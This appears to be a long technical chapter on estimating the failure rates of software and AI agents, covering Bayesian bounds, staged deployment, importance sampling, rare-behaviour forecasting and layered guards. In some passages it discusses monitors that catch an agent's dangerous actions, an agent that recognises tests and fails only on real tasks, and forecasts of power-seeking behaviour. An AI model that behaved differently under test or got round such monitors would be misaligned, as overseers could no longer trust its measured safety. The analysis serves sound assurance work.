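Salako and colleagues show that small differences in the wording of an improvement belief can change what it supports. Suppose again that the agent's assessor is 90% sure of the target for each version. The new version has no tests yet, and the assessor could express 95% confidence in the update in three ways:

| Belief held with 95% confidence | Guaranteed confidence after 1,000 clean old tests | After 50,000 |
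|---|---|---|
| The new version is no worse than the old one | 91.8% | 11% |
| The old version's p is at most 0.001, and the new version is no worse | 94.2% | 11% |
| The new version is no worse, however good or bad the old one is | at least 91.8% | about 95% |

The second belief is stronger than the first because it implies, before any tests, 95% confidence that the new version's p is at most 0.001. The third belief removes the problem with long records by keeping the confidence in the update at 95% whatever the results of the old tests. The assessor can then multiply 95% by the confidence in the old version, which is close to 100% after 50,000 clean tests. Salako and colleagues worked out a weaker form of this belief, which applies to three ranges of the old version's p rather than to every value. With this weaker form, confidence still falls after a very long record.

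The wording of the belief should follow from the evidence. If engineers add an independent monitor that can stop dangerous actions, the new system should fail only on tasks where the old one would also have failed. This supports the third belief, with some doubt because the monitor could cause failures of its own. Repairs to known faults can also support it, since they should help whatever the old p was. Rebuilding a system with better methods supports only the first belief, because better methods produce better systems on average, but this one may be unusually poor. A new language model with higher benchmark scores is more like the rebuilt system, and an extra filter in front of the customer database is more like the monitor.

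The same reasoning applies to a change of setting. If testers give the task types on which the agent fails most often a larger share of the tests than they have in real use, and the tasks within each type resemble real ones, then the agent's p is no higher in use than in the tests. If the testers only expect those types to be harder, because similar systems struggled with them, then the expected value of p is no higher in use, but p itself could be higher.

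Salako and colleagues want the degree of confidence to be based on history, such as how often similar changes have reduced reliability. If one of a firm's last 20 updates made its agent more dangerous, the observed share of harmless updates is 95%, but the 95% lower confidence bound is only 78%. A cautious assessor would use the lower figure, which is near the bottom row of the earlier table, where the new version needs more than 2,000 clean tests. Harmful updates are also difficult to count, because a rise in rare failures may go unnoticed. Average scores are a poor substitute, since an update can raise them and still worsen performance on some tasks, as the retraining that Milletarì and Kundu studied did.

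### Limits on what a replacement inherits

Littlewood and colleagues studied the mean of p for a replacement system rather than a confidence bound. In one of their examples, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system's p is at most 0.001 and 90% sure that the replacement is no worse. The replacement's worst-case mean is 0.11 before any tests, 0.00104 after 1,000 clean tests and 0.001 after 10,000. More clean tests can't bring it below 0.001. A chance that the old system has no faults removes this limit only if it is large enough to outweigh the doubt about the replacement. If that chance is 50%, the mean after 10,000 clean tests is 0.000037.

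Littlewood and colleagues show that using the full distribution for the old system's p as the prior for the new system is optimistic, even when the new system is certain to be better. An assessor might think this choice cautious because of that improvement. For one distribution with a mean of about 0.001, it gives a mean of 0.000083 after 10,000 clean tests of the new system, while the worst case is 0.000138.

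The error arises because an improvement can make a bad system harder to detect. If the new system were as bad as the worst plausible old one, 10,000 tests would almost certainly reveal it. But in the worst case, the improvement lowers such a high p only to about 0.00024. A system with that p still has a 9% chance of passing all the tests, so passing them removes less of the doubt.

### Falling take-over rates

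A self-driving car being tested usually has a human driver who takes over when the automation fails or a dangerous situation develops. These take-overs are much more common than serious accidents and tend to become rarer as the software improves. Engineers can extrapolate this trend with software reliability growth models. These models use the past intervals between failures to predict the next one, assuming that developers try to repair a fault after each failure. Zhao and colleagues fitted several of them to 51 months of Waymo's take-overs, and improved the forecasts by correcting for errors in earlier ones. They recommend the forecasts for planning road tests but not for deciding whether a car is safe.

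One reason is that take-overs depend on the driver as well as the car. Drivers sometimes intervene without need, and sometimes miss a danger but escape harm by luck. As the car improves, they may also pay less attention or trust it too much. Suppose drivers at first take over once every 1,000 miles, always for good reason, and miss 1% of dangerous situations, or about one every 100,000 miles. Later they take over only once every 10,000 miles but miss 20%, or one every 40,000 miles. Take-overs have fallen by 90%, while uncorrected dangers have become two and a half times as common. A company that wants a better take-over rate also has an incentive to discourage its drivers from intervening. Similarly, people who review an agent's actions could reject fewer of them because they have stopped reading carefully.

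The other reason is that a trend over many updates does not guarantee that the latest update is an improvement. Suppose that an agent's failures came after intervals of 100, 200, 400 and 800 tasks, and a model therefore predicts about 1,600 tasks before the next one. If the developer then installs an update that makes the agent fail once in 50 tasks, the prediction stays at about 1,600 until the next failure.

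Zhao and colleagues see one possible role for these models in a safety argument, supplying the starting belief for CBI. The developers would first have to remove unnecessary take-overs from the data and add the missed dangers. They would also have to show that the model's 99% confidence statements had been right about 99% of the time, and few studies have checked growth models at such high confidence levels.

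### Staged deployment

An owner who cannot justify a long period of use may be able to justify a short one, and then use the results to support the next. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes aircraft certification this way. Flight tests may provide only about 1,000 flights, while an aircraft type may make 100 million or more in its lifetime. But the tests only have to support the first six months or so, when few aircraft are flying. Those months then provide evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

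Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how far each stage can extend. In the simplest case, the assessor states only a probability that the system has no dangerous faults, so that p is zero. CBI then finds the worst prior for the remaining doubt, and the guaranteed chance of future success depends only on the ratio of future to past operation. For a 95% chance of no accident in the next stage, the agent would need these starting beliefs:

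| Starting belief that p is zero | Next stage, relative to past clean operation | Next stage after 1,000 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 times | 200 tasks |
| 82% | equal | 1,000 tasks |
| 92% | 5 times | 5,000 tasks |
| 95% | 100 times | 100,000 tasks |

If the stage passes without an accident, the next one can be longer in the same proportion. The 95% applies to each stage separately, and the risk adds up over several stages. Over the whole life of the system, the only guarantee is that the chance of an accident is at most the initial doubt, which is 18% for a starting belief of 82%.

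A belief in zero faults is hard to defend for a language model, so the agent's owner may have to rely on the belief from the running example, 90% confidence that p is at most 0.0001. This allows about 385 tasks after 1,000 clean tests. More clean operation would never extend a stage beyond about 510 tasks, because an agent with a p of exactly 0.0001 has a 5% chance of failing at least once in that many tasks.

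Decisions about cars usually refer to months or years rather than miles. If the fleet stays the same size, a factor of 5 means that one clean year supports the next five. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time. After t years, a factor of k supports a further h years, where

(t + h)² = (k + 1) · t², so h = (√(k + 1) − 1) · t

For k = 5, one clean year supports only another 1.45 years. Faster production shortens this period further. In an example by Bishop and colleagues, five vehicles operate for two years before a factory starts to add ten a month, and the supported period then drops to 10 months. If the factory instead adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the period never drops below 15.4 months.

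Use of a software agent can expand much faster than a fleet of cars. If the next stage is 5,000 tasks, it lasts five days at 1,000 tasks a day but only 72 minutes at 100,000 tasks a day, perhaps ending before anyone has noticed a failure in the first tasks. The owner therefore has to limit the rate so that reports of failures can arrive before the next expansion. Updating the agent in the middle of a stage also invalidates the calculation, because an older version did the earlier tasks.

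## Failures too rare for ordinary testing

Staged deployment lets an owner gather evidence while the system is in use, but only if an early failure would be tolerable. If one failure could kill hundreds of people, the assessor needs to know before deployment that failures are extremely rare. Two papers from 1993 argued that testing cannot establish this for the most demanding requirements.

### One failure in a billion hours

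Civil aviation's limit of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is the usual example. A single unit with exactly that failure rate would run for about 114,000 years, on average, before it failed. By the rule of three, a claim of that rate at 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure:

| Copies running day and night | Time to reach 3 billion hours |
|---|---|
| 1 | 342,000 years |
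| 100 | 3,420 years |
| 10,000 | 34 years |
| 1,000,000 | 4 months |

Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a requirement ten times stricter, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Ten flight computers tested in parallel would take about 114,000 years, on average, to produce one failure, and testers can rarely afford more than ten because the computers are expensive.

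The problem remains under Bayesian inference. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an assessor who starts with no useful knowledge and sees a system run for some period without a failure. That assessor should give it an even chance of running for the same period again without a failure, much as the uniform prior gave the agent in the running example a 50% chance of passing another 1,000 tasks. The assessor can therefore give the system an even chance of surviving a billion hours only after seeing it run for a billion hours without a failure. To conclude from a 1,000-hour test that the median time to first failure is a million hours, the assessor must more or less believe it before the test starts.

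Repairing faults during testing does not help enough either. Butler and Finelli fitted a reliability growth model to six programs from an earlier experiment. In one of them, the failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first repair and 0.0008 after the sixth. The program would receive ten inputs a second in flight, so the requirement allows a failure probability of only about 3 in 10^15 per input. According to the model, the testers would have to remove 23 faults to meet this requirement, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Across the six programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the fitted trend continues.

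Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that act seldom and that testers can run much faster than in real life. The expected test time until a failure is

(time per test) × (inputs per mission) / (failure probability allowed per mission)

If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing. One that receives an input every hour needs 32 years, and one that receives an input every month needs only 16 days. But slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and testers also need time to judge each answer. Receiving inputs less often therefore does little to shorten testing for an agent whose tasks last several minutes, but it might shorten testing a lot for a short program that checks one command at a time.

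Cheaper computing has made longer tests practical since 1993. A developer can run a million copies of a software agent more easily than an airline can fly a million aircraft, although 3 billion hours at $1 an hour would still cost $3 billion. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that simulation has made very long tests feasible, but they point out that doubts about the test equipment and the oracle then matter more. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the system fails once every 1,000 hours and the oracle misses those failures. This possibility alone adds one failure per million hours to the expected rate, 1,000 times the aviation limit.

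They also correct a common misreading of their earlier paper. The limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the budget and the confidence required. Other writers cite the paper for a fixed limit, often a failure probability of 0.0001 or 0.00001 per demand, but it contains no such number.

### Which uses need extreme reliability

The failure probability that a use can tolerate depends on the harm from one failure and on the number of occasions for it. Aviation's limit sounds extravagant for a single flight, but Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper calculates that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. The same approach gives very different levels for other uses:

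| Use | Tolerable failure rate or probability |
|---|---|
| Safety processor for urban trains | 1 in 10^12 per hour |
| Critical aircraft systems | 1 in 10^9 per hour |
| Protection systems of the UK EPR, a reactor design | 1 in 10^9 per demand |
| Driverless car matching RAND's human death rate, at 25 miles per hour | about 1 in 3.7 million per hour |
| Agent with a 99% chance of completing 1,000 tasks | about 1 in 100,000 per task |
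| Severe failures in Zhao's billing service | 1 in 40 per task |

A learned component that could bring down an aircraft by itself would need to meet reliability levels near the top of the range. Most current uses of language models require less. Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, observes that developers have mostly deployed them in lower-stakes work and that they remain largely absent from safety-critical systems. Some safety-critical uses also have modest requirements. Littlewood and Strigini cite robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk.

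A service with a vast number of users may need to be extremely reliable even if each conversation seems harmless. If it answers a billion requests a year and its owner accepts a 10% chance of a catastrophic answer in that time, the probability p of such an answer to any one request must be at most one in 10 billion. This limit applies only to catastrophic answers, and a rate of a few in 10,000 might be acceptable for ordinary breaches of a content policy.

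### Sampling aimed at failures

Ordinary testing spends most of its effort on tasks that the agent handles well. Importance sampling instead tests risky tasks more often than they occur in use, then gives each failure a weight that corrects for the excess. With the notation used earlier for tests that differ from use, the estimate of p after n tests is

(1/n) · Σ (1 if test i failed, otherwise 0) · P(x_i)/P_test(x_i)

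If testers chose a task 900 times as often as it occurs in use, its weight is 1/900. Without the weights, the result would be the failure rate under test conditions.

Suppose one in 1,000 of the agent's tasks is a request to delete data, and the agent fails dangerously on 2% of these requests and on no other tasks. Its p is 0.00002. A random sample of 1,000 tasks contains about one deletion request and has a 98% chance of containing no failures. If the testers run 900 deletion requests and 100 other tasks instead, they should see about 18 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.9, or 0.00111, so the estimate is 18 × 0.00111/1,000 = 0.00002, with a standard error of about 23% of the estimate. Random sampling would need about 920,000 tasks for the same precision.

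The saving depends on the testers knowing which kinds of task the agent fails on. Suppose the agent also fails on every task that mentions a leap day, and that such tasks make up one in 2,000 of its use. The true p is then 0.00052. The 100 other tasks have only a 5% chance of including a leap-day task, so in 95% of campaigns the estimate stays near 0.00002, which is 26 times too low. Testers can't detect this from the standard error, because it is also calculated from the failures they found. In most of the remaining campaigns, a single failure with a weight of 10 pushes the estimate to about 0.01, which is 19 times too high. The estimates average out to the true p over many campaigns, even though nearly all of them are badly wrong.

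The weighting formula is right on average only if every task on which the agent can fail has some chance of selection, so it would not have been if the testers had left out leap days altogether. Testers can ensure this by drawing a share λ of the tests from the operational profile itself, which also keeps every weight below 1/λ. This is called defensive sampling, and in the example λ is about 0.1.

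An estimate from importance sampling is therefore a poor substitute for a confidence bound. With 100 clean tests of everything except deletion, the exact method gives an upper bound of 3.0% on the failure probability for those tasks at 95% confidence. The assessor's bound on the agent's overall p is about the same, far worse than the 0.3% from 1,000 clean random tests. Owners who need both an estimate and a bound have to run enough ordinary tests as well as the targeted ones.

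### The five-nines study

The examples above assume that testers already know which tasks are risky. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) use an algorithm to find them. "Five nines" means 99.999% success, or a failure probability of 0.00001. Random sampling takes about 10 million tests to estimate a probability that small with a standard error of a tenth of its value.

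The researchers built nine templates from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each template is one problem with blanks for names and numbers, which can be filled in to make roughly 100,000 versions. They tested three small language models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered each version several times and failed it if its most common answer was wrong or there was a tie.

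The failures clustered around particular values. In a problem about coloured balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7, although the model handled most other fractions well. In a recipe problem, 86% of Qwen's failures occurred when the water term in the sugar-to-water ratio was 1. The model tended to convert cups into teaspoons, which the problem did not call for.

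The algorithm, called the cross-entropy method, exploits this clustering in four steps:

1. It starts by choosing every value for every blank equally often.
2. It tests a batch of problems and counts which values appear in the failures, with weights that correct for its own choices.
3. It moves the selection probabilities a tenth of the way towards those counts and tests another batch, for ten rounds in all.
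4. It mixes the result with the original equal choice, as in defensive sampling, and computes the weighted failure rate.

The largest reduction in tests was 156-fold, for Gemini on one template with votes of 16 answers. For every other combination of model, template and number of votes, the reduction was about 17-fold or less, and often below 3-fold. Where Gemini failed on 2.6% of problems, there was almost no reduction, because its failures were both common and spread out.

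Kim and colleagues also show that models with nearly perfect scores can differ in reliability. On one template with votes of 16, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of problems, Gemini on 0.033% and Qwen on 0.061%. An ordinary benchmark of a few hundred questions could not detect these differences.

The lowest failure rate the study estimated was 0.017%, 17 times the five-nines limit its title refers to. Where a model had no failures, the researchers report an upper bound of 0.00053%, the exact bound for a million independent tests. But the tests were not independent, because the researchers drew them repeatedly from stored answers. For Qwen with 16-answer votes, the store held only 16 answers to each of about 100,000 problems, enough for about 100,000 independent votes. That many votes without a failure would support a bound of 0.0053%, ten times higher.

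The reported savings are also hard to reproduce in practice. Kim and colleagues tried many batch sizes and kept the best among those whose confidence intervals contained the true failure rate about as often as they should. They could check this because they had already run the models on the whole set of problems. An assessor who doesn't know the failure rate can't choose a batch size this way. Kim and colleagues also counted a vote of 16 answers as one test when they calculated the savings. The method worked less well with fewer answers per vote, when more of the failures were random slips.

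To apply the method to an agent, testers would have to describe its tasks as a list of blanks and the values that can fill them, and know how often each value occurs in use. In the study, all values had the same frequency. A program can also check the single correct answer to a mathematics problem, whereas a person may need several minutes to recognise that an agent's action is dangerous. The method is most promising for narrow, repetitive tasks, such as refunds that vary only in amount, currency and date.

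### Extrapolation to deployment scale

Importance sampling still requires the tester to observe failures. Another approach uses the tasks on which a failure came closest to happening. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the failure probability of each individual request, written q(x) here. A tester can estimate q(x) by repeating the request. If the failure is producing a particular harmful text, a tester with access to the model's word probabilities can calculate q(x) directly, even if the model would produce that text only once in a billion attempts.

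In a larger set of requests, the largest q(x) tends to be higher, because there are more chances to include a bad one. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests a simple curve for this growth. If Q(n) is the largest failure probability expected among n requests, then

−ln Q(n) = c · n^(−β)

The tester fits c and β to the most failure-prone requests in the sample and reads off Q(n) for the number expected in deployment. In the following invented example, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −ln Q(n) by 0.8:

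| Requests | Largest failure probability among them |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 1,900 |

Running 1,000 requests once each would almost certainly have shown no failure. According to the forecast, the worst of a million requests may be more than 1,000 times as dangerous as the worst one tested.

Jones and colleagues report that such forecasts predicted the appearance of several kinds of bad behaviour, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis and power-seeking actions, at deployment scales up to 1,000 times that of the test. This is useful evidence that failure probabilities can follow a regular pattern, but the forecast is an estimate, not an upper bound.

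One reason is that small errors in the fit grow as the forecast extends further beyond the sample. If the multiplier in the example were 0.75 instead of 0.8 beyond the first 1,000 requests, the forecast for a million would be 1 in 500, and with 0.85 it would be 1 in 8,500. A confidence interval can cover this error if the curve has the right shape, but not a separate group of failures that the sample missed. Suppose that one request in 100,000 contains a phrase that always makes the model fail. A sample of 1,000 requests has a 99% chance of missing the phrase, in which case the fitted curve would be the same as if the phrase did not exist. But about ten in a million requests would contain the phrase, and the model would fail on all of them. The forecast also assumes that requests in deployment come from the same distribution as the sample, and attackers have an incentive to change that distribution.

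### A second channel that may be free of faults

Engineers have long built reliable hardware from less reliable parts by duplicating them, since parts that fail independently seldom fail together. The software equivalent is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine their outputs by vote.

Butler and Finelli show how much a reliability estimate depends on assuming that versions of a program fail independently. Suppose three versions vote once a second and each fails once in a million executions. If they fail independently, the chance of a wrong majority in an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, the chance could be as high as 0.5%, about 500,000 times as much, and testers would have to test the whole system to rule that out.

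Experiments suggest that separately written programs do not fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure suggests that the input is hard and that the other versions may fail on it too. The same inputs could likewise be hard for two language models that check each other.

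A different argument works if the second channel is so simple that it may contain no faults at all. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, describe a result by Littlewood and Rushby for systems that fail only when both channels fail:

system failure probability ≤ (p of the first channel) × (chance that the second channel is faulty)

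In the running example, the first channel is the agent and the second is a short program that blocks deletions. If the agent attempts a dangerous deletion on one task in 1,000 and the program has a 1% chance of being faulty, the bound is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001.

The proof assumes the worst case, in which a faulty program fails whenever the agent does. A faultless program never fails, so harm requires both a dangerous attempt and a faulty program. An assessor who knows the probabilities of these two events can multiply them, because the next task does not affect whether the program has a fault. A hard task only makes the agent more likely to fail. The assessor cannot simply multiply the failure probabilities of two faulty channels, because a hard task could make both fail together.

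In practice, the assessor is unsure of both numbers. Zhao and colleagues report that the assessor can then multiply the two bounds and add the two doubts, however the doubts are related. For example, an assessor who is 95% sure that the agent's p is at most 0.001, and 95% sure that the chance of a faulty program is at most 0.01, can be at least 90% sure that the system's failure probability is at most 0.00001.

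The argument is even stronger over a long period. Normally, keeping the same chance of no failure over ten times as many tasks requires a p ten times smaller. But a 99% chance that the blocking program is faultless gives a 99% chance of no dangerous deletion over any number of tasks, as long as neither the program nor its working conditions change.

### How to assess the chance of faultlessness

The 1% in this example also needs evidence. A program either has faults or does not, so its chance of being faulty means the proportion that would have faults if the same kind of team wrote many such programs in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that practices that prevent and remove faults are evidence that a program may be faultless, not that it has some particular small failure rate. They also complained that nobody collects data on how often "proved" properties later turn out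 to be false. A proof can contain mistakes, and it applies to a formal description of the program, which may not match the program itself.

Records of earlier products give only modest confidence that the next one is faultless. If an assessor starts with no knowledge of the process and all n earlier products were faultless, the probability that the next one is faultless is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten faultless products give 92%, and reaching 99% requires 98. In practice, the assessor knows only that the earlier products have not failed so far, and they may still contain faults.

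Zhao and colleagues model this with conservative priors. In one example, the assessor starts with a 5% doubt that the process produces faultless programs at least 90% of the time, and assumes that any faulty program has a 0.001 probability of failing each test. Ten earlier products that each passed 10,000 tests reduce the doubt to 2.1%. Another 40 such products would reduce it to 0.05%, but running a million tests on each of the original ten would leave it at 2.1%, because 10,000 tests are enough to expose a faulty program. If a faulty program had only a one-in-a-million probability of failing each test, the ten products would barely reduce the doubt.

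Clean tests of the program itself also help. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, ask the assessor for a prior probability that the program is faultless and for the likely values of p if it is not. How much the tests help depends heavily on those values. Suppose the assessor gives the blocking program a 50% chance of being faultless. 10,000 clean tests raise that chance to 99.995% if a faulty version would have a p of one in a thousand, but only to 50.2% if it would have a p of one in a million.

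### Little trust in the learned part

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend this kind of design generally. Their argument starts from the limits of testing. High confidence in a conventional critical system comes mainly from understanding thoroughly how it works, and engineers lack that understanding of a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on examples. They therefore want designers to trust the learned part as little as possible and to surround it with simpler systems that can detect and stop its errors.

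With defence in depth, an agent's own training might make dangerous actions rare, a separate monitor might catch most of those that remain, a short program might block the worst of them, and backups might limit the damage. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this approach with attempts to make the learned component trustworthy through training and examination. They see merit in both and describe a spectrum between them. An assessor who multiplies the layers' failure probabilities still has to justify doing so.

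The main difficulty is that a guard must recognise danger. A self-driving car's guard has to detect other vehicles, which usually requires machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and suggest several levels of guards, where simpler or different systems check the learned guards and conventional software forms the last level. They also suggest narrowing the conditions in which each guard has to work.

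A simple last level may not be possible for a general-purpose agent. A short program can block a delete command, but an agent with broad access to a computer could destroy the same file by overwriting it. No short program can decide whether an email contains ruinous financial advice. A guard against such emails has to interpret language, so it will probably be another language model, and hardly anyone would give such a model a 99% chance of being faultless. If the guard is certain to have some fault, the two-channel bound is no better than the agent's own p.

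A learned guard can still reduce the risk, but the owner has to measure how often it misses the agent's own dangerous actions. To show with 95% confidence that the guard misses fewer than 10% of them, it must catch 29 out of 29. An agent with a p of 0.001 takes about 29,000 tasks to produce 29 dangerous actions. Staged examples would be quicker, but they may be easier to recognise than the agent's real mistakes.

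The owner can also change what the agent is able to do so that a simple guard becomes possible. If the agent can reach the customer database only through a small program that cannot delete or overwrite records, the two-channel argument covers the loss of those records. For harmful emails and other dangers that no simple program can recognise, the owner has only the evidence from tests and use.

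## From a reliability bound to a decision on trust

Whether the owner should use the agent depends on what a failure costs as well as on how likely it is. Suppose that each successful task earns one unit of money and each dangerous failure costs 500 units. The expected gain per task is

(1 − p) · 1 − p · 500 = 1 − 501p

Using the agent produces a gain on average if p is below 1/501, or about 0.2%. After 1,000 clean tests, the mean of p under the uniform prior is 0.1%, which is below that limit and gives an expected gain of about 500 units over the next 1,000 tasks. The 95% upper bound from the counts is 0.3%, which is above the limit, and an agent with that p would lose about 500 units on average over the same number of tasks. An owner who goes by the mean would start using the agent now, while one who goes by the bound would wait for another 500 clean tests, because 1,500 clean tests bring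 the bound down to 0.2%.

### Deciding by the mean

If the owner cares only about expected money, the mean m of p is all that matters. Averaging 1 − 501p over the assessor's probabilities gives 1 − 501m, however spread out they are. By this reasoning, an owner who waits for the bound on p to fall gives up an expected 500 units per 1,000 tasks, even though the uniform prior already gives an 86% probability that p is below the break-even value.

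The same reasoning gives the value of further testing. With the uniform prior, the next 500 tests would change the decision only if at least two of them failed, an outcome with a probability of about 11%. Even two failures would leave the agent very close to break-even. The 500 tests are therefore worth only about 18 units to an owner who must commit to 1,000 tasks in advance, and about 1,800 to one who must commit to 100,000.

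Means are also easy to combine, because the expected number of failures across several agents is the sum of the expected numbers for each agent. Adding the agents' 95% upper bounds does not generally give a 95% upper bound for the total. If ten agents have unrelated weaknesses, the sum will usually be far above that bound, because all ten are unlikely to be near their upper bounds at once.

### Deciding by the bound

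The main objection to the mean is that it depends on the prior, and a clean record does little to correct a wrong one. The Jeffreys prior gives a mean of 0.05% after the same tests, half the figure from the uniform prior. If the agent instead comes from the market described earlier, where 99 of every 100 agents have a p of 0.5% and the other has a p of 0.01%, the mean is 0.22% and the owner should expect a loss. The bound from the counts is 0.3% in all three cases.

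Choosing a prior for convenience can also lead to trusting bad agents. The posterior mean of p falls below the break-even value after 500 clean tests with the uniform prior and after only 250 with the Jeffreys prior. An agent with a p of 0.4%, twice the break-even value, has a 13% chance of passing 500 tests and a 37% chance of passing 250, but only about a 0.2% chance of passing the 1,500 tests that the bound requires.

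Some losses are also too large for good results elsewhere to offset. The mean can understate the risk of such a loss, as in the earlier example of an owner who could tolerate one failure but not two. If the owner's firm could survive four dangerous failures but not five, its chance of ruin in 1,000 tasks is 0.4% when p is known to be 0.1%. With the uniform prior and the clean record, the mean of p is the same, but the chance of ruin is 3.1%.

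Strigini and Wright note that the public usually finds the risk of one large accident less acceptable than the same expected loss spread over small ones, and that some safety regulators include this aversion in their criteria. They also consider a system with an acceptable lifetime probability of an accident, lower than that of a more predictable rival, but with a 1% chance that its true probability is 50 times the target. They expect many decision makers to reject this system even though the rival is more likely to have an accident, partly because they would regret accepting it if its true probability turned out to be that high.

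The preference for predictability may be a habit rather than a considered judgement. In experiments that Strigini and Wright report, lay people chose between games of chance or between medicines with different risks of side effects. They responded correctly to differences in the mean probability of failure, but when the options differed in spread, they often chose the more predictable one even though it gave them a lower chance of winning.

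A confidence requirement can even be less cautious than a limit on the mean. Strigini and Wright point out that a limit on p under IEC 61508, the standard for electronic control systems, could apply to the mean or could require a minimum confidence that p is below it. Two invented agents show how these readings conflict at a limit of 0.2%:

| Assessor's belief about p | Mean of p | Confidence that p is below 0.2% |
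|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of 0, 10% chance of 1% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 96% chance of 0.1%, 4% chance of 10% | 0.5% | 96% |

The first agent meets the limit on the mean but not the 95% confidence requirement. The second meets the confidence requirement, but its owner would lose about 1.5 units per task. A 95% requirement doesn't limit how bad the agent might be in the remaining 5% of cases.

### A worst-case mean

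A middle course is to use the highest mean that the assessor's partial prior belief allows. If the assessor was 90% sure before the tests that p is at most 0.0001, the worst-case mean after 1,000 clean tests is 0.014%, far below the break-even value. Even an assessor who was only about 3% sure would have a worst-case mean below 0.2%.

This result leaves out the earlier possibility that the agent recognises every test but fails on every real task. If the assessor with 90% belief in the target gives that possibility a probability above about 0.15%, the worst-case mean exceeds the limit. Whether the owner should use the agent then depends much more on this small probability than on whether belief in the target is 3% or 90%.

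Decision theorists call this rule Γ-maximin, where Γ is the set of priors that the assessor allows. The assessor finds the lowest expected benefit of each action under any of those priors, then chooses the action for which this value is highest. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* describes conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) as a special case with two actions, accepting or rejecting the system. The benefit of accepting is the chance that the next m tasks succeed, and the benefit of rejecting is the smallest chance that the assessor would find acceptable. An owner who wants at least an 85% chance of 1,000 further tasks without a dangerous failure would accept the agent, because the guaranteed chance is 88%.

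If the benefit is money, accepting the agent is worth 1 − 501m per task at the worst-case mean. Rejecting it is worth zero if the tasks are left undone. But if people now do the same tasks, earn the same amounts and fail dangerously on 0.3% of them, rejecting the agent costs the owner about 0.5 units per task. The agent then only needs a dangerous failure rate below 0.3%. An assessor who assumes that rejection is harmless could therefore reject an agent that is safer than the people doing the tasks now.

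### The cost of rejecting good systems

Suppose the agent's true p is 0.05%, a quarter of the break-even value. It would earn about 0.75 units per task, yet it has a 53% chance of failing at least once in 1,500 tests. After one failure, the 95% bound stays above the limit until about 2,375 tests have been run in total. The owner loses the income from this agent while testing continues, and loses all of it if the budget runs out before then.

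In the comparison described earlier, CBI required about ten times as many tests as a uniform prior when no test failed. The difference was 42,259 tests, or about six weeks of testing at 1,000 tests a day. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, the ratio is smaller after failures, but CBI still requires more tests. With nine failures, CBI requires 245,460 tests and the uniform prior requires 46,239.

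With some starting beliefs, a single failure makes a reliability requirement impossible to meet, however much testing follows. In that comparison, the assessor divides the values of p into three ranges: almost perfect, very reliable and everything worse. After a failure, the guaranteed chance of m further successes cannot exceed (1 − y)^m, where y is the upper end of the middle range. A requirement of 99% over the next 46 tasks therefore cannot be met after a failure if y is above about 0.02%. The assessor should check this before testing begins, to avoid spending the test budget on a requirement that one failure would rule out.

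### Limits in nuclear and industrial safety

In most applications, American nuclear guidance starts by comparing the mean of the calculated risk with a limit, according to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guide to uncertainty quoted by Strigini and Wright. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 applies such limits to changes at existing plants. If a change raises the expected frequency of core damage by less than one in a million per reactor-year, the NRC will consider it even if the operator has not calculated the plant's total frequency. If there are signs that the total is well above one in 10,000, the operator should look for ways to lower it rather than raise it.

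The NRC calls these limits "indicative" and judges each application as a whole. The operator must also show that the change keeps sufficient safety margins and does not weaken the plant's layers of defence, for example by introducing a cause that could disable several parts at once.

According to the text reprinted by J. J. Keller, another American rule, on radioactive waste, requires applicants to show with at least 95% statistical confidence that both the mean and the median of their estimated radiation doses meet the legal limits. This is stricter than requiring only that the mean meet the limit, but it still allows some individual estimates to exceed it.

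IEC 61508 uses confidence levels for software with a record of past operation. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives test counts for the standard that match the rule of three. For systems that act on demand, the limits for the standard's four safety integrity levels are one failure in 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 demands. By these counts alone, the agent's 1,000 clean tests would support the second level but not the third. The method appears in an annex that *BS IEC 61508-7* (BSI, 2000) labels "informative", meaning that it offers guidance and sets no requirement.

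Ladkin and Littlewood warn against simply plugging numbers into a reliability formula when future inputs may differ even slightly from past ones. In one of their examples, a particular input switches a program into a maintenance mode in which its critical function stops working. The supplier's records contain no such inputs, so a customer whose system occasionally sends one will see failures that could not be predicted from those records.

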